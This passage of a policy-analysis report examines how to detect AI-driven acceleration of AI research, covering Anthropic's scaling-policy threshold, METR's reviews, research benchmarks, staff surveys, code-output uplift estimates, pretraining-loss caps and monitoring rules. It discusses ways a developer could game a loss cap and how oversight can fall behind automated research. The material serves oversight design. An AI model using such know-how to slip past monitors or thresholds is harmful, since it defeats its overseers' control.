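A steeper trend in either measure could mean that learning procedures improved faster, that developers increased their compute faster, or both. Suppose an old procedure reached a loss of 0.90 with 10^25 operations, and a new one reached 0.76 with 10^26. If the old procedure would have reached 0.84 with 10^26 operations, the extra compute accounts for 0.06 of the fall and the new procedure for 0.08. If the old procedure would have reached 0.78, the new one accounts for only 0.02.

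The trend in loss cannot distinguish these cases. To do that, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used, and the developer would need to train models with the old procedure at more than one compute budget to show how its loss falls with compute. METR found that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster, which rules out one explanation for the company's acceleration. There is no comparable finding to distinguish the cases for OpenAI's loss curve, and gw's account involves both.

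Better data complicates the comparison further. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the public datasets and recipes discussed in the section on small tests. It scored the models on ten benchmarks because comparing losses on a fixed text would have been unfair to models trained on different data. A company's loss curve has the same problem if its training data changed between models.

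Cotra estimates how much procedures would have to improve to produce a doubling like Anthropic's. Write c for the yearly growth in training compute and m for the yearly growth from better algorithms, both on a logarithmic scale, and assume that capability grows at c + m. If the total doubles while c stays the same, the new rate of algorithmic progress m′ satisfies

m′/m = 2 + c/m

Algorithmic progress has to become 3 times as fast if compute and algorithms contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra gives the same range, about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

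The next step is to convert the speedup in algorithmic progress into an increase in effective research labor. If research output depends equally on labor and on compute for experiments, and that compute stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labor. Making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

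This calculation shows how much AI must have helped if it caused the doubling, but not that it did. The staff's estimates are independent of the index, but people may misjudge how much a tool speeds up their work. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes another way progress can speed up without more research effort. Gains are easier to find in some periods, and reinforcement learning seems to have created such a period. During such a period, a team of constant size would make faster progress with or without AI assistants.

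Timing is a partial check on whether AI caused an acceleration. An AI system can contribute only to models still in development when researchers start using it, so an acceleration that began before capable research agents were in use must have had another cause. A more direct test would be to give comparable research teams the same compute and training problem, let only some use the latest AI models, and compare the resulting procedures in full-length runs.

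## Early indicators and safety thresholds

A safety rule can require stronger safeguards once AI speeds up AI development by a set amount. If the rule relies on trends across finished models, it will trigger late, because a new trend becomes clear only after several models have finished training.

### How long confirmation takes

Suppose researchers at a company start working twice as fast in month 0. The company can't use their discoveries until its next large training run, and it fixes the learning procedure for that run in month 6. It tests the resulting model in month 12, and a new model follows every six months. The table assumes a capability index that used to rise by 15 points a year. It compares a lasting doubling with a one-time jump in scores that doesn't change how fast they rise.

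| Month | Event | Points above the old trend, research twice as fast | Points above the old trend, single jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | research speeds up | – | – |
| 6 | next large run fixes its procedure | – | – |
| 12 | first model tested | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 18 | second model tested | 15 | 7.5 |
| 24 | third model tested | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The first model fits both explanations equally well. The second leaves room for doubt, because if individual models typically land 4 points above or below their trend, two of them can easily differ by 6 points by chance. The third is 15 points further above the old trend than the first, a gap that chance would rarely produce. By then the company has done research that would have taken four years at the old pace, and no tested model yet includes the latest six months of work.

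Releasing models more often helps less than one might expect. Three models released two months apart would be 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points above the old trend, and chance alone could produce the 5-point difference between the first and the last.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought this could be the start of an acceleration but that it was "too early to tell". In November 2026, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled about a year earlier.

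### What Anthropic's threshold counts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress across models, and has several conditions:

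1. Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year.
2. The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
4. Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

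The choice of baseline can move the threshold considerably. If normal progress without AI is 15 index points a year, but the fastest sustained stretch was 18, the company has to reach 36 points a year rather than 30 to meet the doubling threshold. The policy also distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition of doubling in April, after readers found the earlier wording unclear.

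### From the August report to the November filing

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had accelerated its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

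METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

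METR's interval for the speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which is far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The same underlying pace could therefore produce an estimate on either side of a sharp threshold at 2. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic revised its position in the filings for its stock market listing. On October 26 it warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward, and on November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

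One day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. On November 6, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

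Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for recording critical development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and for concerning behavior by people and AI systems. The plan also includes security research, systematic alignment assessments and externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to them on its own. In the November filing, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold would mean.

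### Acting on forecasts or on outcomes

In the timeline above, a company that acts on a correct forecast in month 0 has its safeguards in place two years before results from the third model confirm the trend. If the forecast is wrong, the company pays for safeguards it did not need.

Let q be the probability that the acceleration is real. Let h be the monthly harm from lacking safeguards during a real acceleration, and c the monthly cost of unnecessary safeguards. Acting on the forecast is better than waiting when q · h > (1 − q) · c, or

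q > c/(c + h)

If lacking necessary safeguards does nine times as much harm as having unnecessary ones, a 10% chance that they are needed is enough to justify adopting them. Waiting for confirmation makes sense only if false alarms do a lot of harm compared with acting late. Developers can therefore introduce less disruptive safeguards, such as better records, earlier than they would pause training.

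Outsiders cannot check q. Anthropic's November filing does not specify which future models it refers to, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. Anthropic also redacted the forecasts from METR's assessment. A developer that controls both the forecast and the evidence can also influence when its own trigger is reached.

Forecasts by well-informed people have been wrong too. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Relying on their forecasts would have delayed the trigger in this case. Outcomes are easier to check, but only for people with access to them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. A trend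 fitted to public models would leave that model out.

### Benchmarks of AI research

An evaluator can test a model's research ability as soon as the model exists, months before its work affects a successor. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm, such as supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling or removing unwanted knowledge.

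The agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the algorithm, and can check its ideas against a quick proxy as often as it likes. It then hands over only its code. The evaluators run this code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the model with a final metric that the agent could not consult. They run the original algorithm under the same conditions. (Two of the tasks, averaging the weights of existing models and removing weights from a model, involve no training.)

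A score of 0 corresponds to an uninformative model, 0.1 to the original algorithm, and 1 to the theoretical optimum. The mean score was 0.166 across 290 attempts by 29 configurations of six AI systems. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the result was worse than the original algorithm.

Large gains produce small scores on this scale, so a mean of 0.166 represents more progress than it seems to. One hypothetical submission in the paper reduces perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from 53.4 to 16.2. The loss then falls from 3.98 to 2.79, which is 30% of the way to zero and gives a score of 0.37. No language model can reach a loss of zero, so none can score 1 on that task.

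Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and altered things such as hyperparameters, training budgets or checkpointing. The 122 that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Agents changed the learning procedure more often when they used more reasoning effort, so part of this gap may reflect better agents rather than a better kind of change.

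The 12-hour run reveals gains that fade soon after the agent's own tests. It cannot show the benefit of an idea that the agent dropped because of a poor proxy result, or of one that helps only in a larger model or a longer run. The agent passes on no notes or tools, so the benchmark also misses changes that make later work easier. It measures what agents can do in a small repository, which may differ from what they contribute inside a company.

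Older benchmarks are also becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

Outside evaluators already assess some models before release. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, including a constrained version of the nanogpt speedrun. Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

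### Staff surveys

Researchers notice a change in their own work long before a new model appears, so companies ask them about it. In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold increase in output.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with the tools, and Anthropic's staff have more.

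METR reviewed the survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative answer. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence. It asked for more leading indicators and warned that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

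### What eight times as much code implies

Output counts avoid asking people how fast they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises. (The estimate is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.)

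Coding is only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic model gives

uplift = (increase in code)^0.5 × (increase in other work)^0.5

With eight times as much code and no change in other work, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. This model assumes a particular degree to which extra code can replace other work, but other assumptions give similar answers:

| Can code replace other work? | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
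|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Partly | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Mostly | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code can hardly replace other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they then need each hour of coding to become far more productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can mostly replace other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce that much code.

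These estimates treat all new code as equivalent to the old. In the METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with wide uncertainty. Correcting for the extra lines reduces the increase at Anthropic from 8 to 4.4 times. Kwa also assumed that AI speeds up important code less than routine code, and got an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. People may also write code of little value because writing it is now easy or enjoyable. Kwa's overall estimate was about 2.5.

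Lines of code per person worked well as an early warning. The count reached 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, well before METR assessed finished models. But it would rise just as much if agents wrote thousands of useless variants of an optimizer, and it would barely change if one short edit doubled training efficiency.

### Why a doubling may come late

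Research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by only 1.77 times, and doubling research speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa thinks an uplift that large would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding, so AI would already have transformed the company's work by the time the rule triggered.

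The threshold also leaves out growth in compute, even though more compute speeds up research. If compute rose eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be about 5.1 times as fast as before, but the speedup due to AI would have only just reached a factor of 2.

Cotra estimated that a similar doubling would need an uplift of about ten. Estimates of 3.5 and 10 for the same threshold are too far apart to tell from a measured uplift whether a company has crossed it. A rising uplift is still a good reason to look more closely.

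### Metrics of automation

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March, propose a wider set of metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and say little about other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. For a monitor concerned with delayed gains, several of their metrics could move early, but each has a blind spot:

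| Metric | What an early change could indicate | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized comparisons of work with and without AI | faster completion of research tasks | tasks whose value appears only in later projects |
| Researchers' use of time | AI taking over coding or analysis | whether the freed time produces better procedures |
| Number of researchers | fewer people needed for the same work | automation at a company that is still hiring |
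| Distribution of compute | more compute for automated experiments | better procedures found with the same compute |
| Capital's share of research spending | machines replacing paid labor | the difference between automation and a large chip purchase |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI choosing which changes to adopt | whether those choices are good |

Randomized comparisons provide the strongest evidence in principle, but they are becoming hard to run. Kwa reports that METR could not run a newer one because developers were too unwilling to work without AI.

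Chan and colleagues recommend combining the metrics, since none tracks automation perfectly. For example, they would be concerned if AI made more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. They also distinguish the speed of research from the oversight gap, which is the difference between how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. Because AI produces more code and experiments than people can review, automation can widen this gap even if progress does not speed up, and a threshold based only on speed would not detect the change.

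One proposal is for companies to report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, possibly as industry totals. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The company also plans to give independent evaluators working inside it access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

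### Capping pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, he also proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone.

Loss has an advantage over a capability index because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. Loss is also a definite number, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They also think a third party could easily build a shared test set to make companies' losses comparable.

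A cap on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes Kaplan's view, developers can also shift loss through the design of training or the format of the test, and a cap would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

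A cap based on loss could block the wrong model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and an index score of 137, while o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and a score of 149. A cap that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

In an extreme example of manipulation from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might struggle with an unusual tokenizer, a different training objective or data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data and briefly train the model further to reveal hidden ability.

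A less obvious way to stay above the loss limit is to leave out learning rate decay, which a developer could do without intending to deceive anyone. Pretraining without decay can give a higher loss but a better model after fine-tuning, as in the experiments on later training stages. An auditor could guard against this by briefly training a copy of the model with a decaying learning rate and measuring its loss.

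### Progress that accumulates under a cap

A cap on loss does not stop researchers from finding better learning procedures. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Other developers could steal it, or the company could use it all at once if it broke the agreement or the cap was lifted.

Suppose better procedures make training three times as efficient each year, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05) with effective compute C. Without a cap, the reducible loss would fall by about 5% a year. After a two-year cap, the first unrestricted run could be nine times as efficient and have a reducible loss about 10% lower, even with no additional compute. Someone tracking only the loss would see no change for two years and then a sudden drop.

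The actual jump would be hard to predict, because the cap also prevents full-scale tests. Researchers would have chosen the new procedures based on smaller runs, where some gains are misleadingly large and others have yet to appear. Improvements may also overlap, so their combined effect would be smaller than the sum of their separate gains.

One partial remedy is to track how much compute a developer needs to reach the capped loss. If a run needed 10^26 operations when the cap began and a later one needs 10^25, the procedures have become ten times as efficient at that loss. This would reveal much of the overhang without anyone training a stronger model, but it could underestimate the benefit of procedures whose advantage grows with scale.

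Larsen and colleagues favor a cap despite these problems. Nearly every way of slowing AI development creates some overhang. For example, a company that moves compute away from research can later move it back. They argue that an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift the cap gradually or never. They would also prefer to limit progress in pretraining algorithms.

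They worry more that current pretrained models may already be good enough that later training alone might turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could probably build still more capable systems despite the cap. A lasting slowdown would therefore need limits on more than pretraining loss.

### Rules for monitoring

The evaluation errors in the earlier sections suggest several rules for monitoring a system that improves AI training. The table separates existing practice from inference.

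| Rule | Practice or plan so far | Inference from the evaluation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Log adopted and rejected changes | Anthropic plans to record critical development activity | record the horizon, model size and date of every decision |
| Retest a random sample at longer horizons | some research studies keep complete records of every run | make sampling a regular duty for developers |
| Keep tests that the improver never sees | *AI4AI-Bench* hides its final metric, and METR runs some tests of its own | replace tests after their results have guided later changes |
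| Run periodic swap tests | a few studies of self-improving agents | run one whenever a new model takes over research work |
| Record forecasts before the outcome | METR has seen Anthropic's internal forecasts | deposit them with an evaluator and score them later |

A useful log records when each improvement was discovered and when it was first used in a large run. If the gap between the two dates grows, the developer is accumulating unused progress. The dates would also show whether a sharp rise in the next model's score comes from recent research or from a backlog. The log would be valuable to competitors and thieves, so evaluators inside the company are better placed to check it than the public.

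The random sample should include adopted changes as well as rejected ones, to catch gains that fade. Suppose an AI agent has rejected 2,000 changes, and when a random 30 of them are retested in longer runs, one beats the adopted procedure. The best estimate is that the agent missed 67 improvements, but the 95% interval is about 2 to 340. A small sample can therefore show that a search is missing valuable changes, but not how many. If each original test took one unit of compute and each longer run takes ten, retesting 30 changes adds 15% to the compute used by the search.

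Hidden tests need the same care as any reused test. An evaluator can report only whether a change passed, as REUSE does, or set aside some tasks to use once.

*AI4AI-Bench* already has most of what a swap test needs, because every system starts from the same repositories with the same time and hardware. A developer could run it with each new generation of its research model, keeping the reasoning effort and surrounding software fixed. To catch delayed gains, the developer would need to train some of the resulting procedures for much longer than 12 hours and let some of the agents continue for several rounds with their notes and tools intact.
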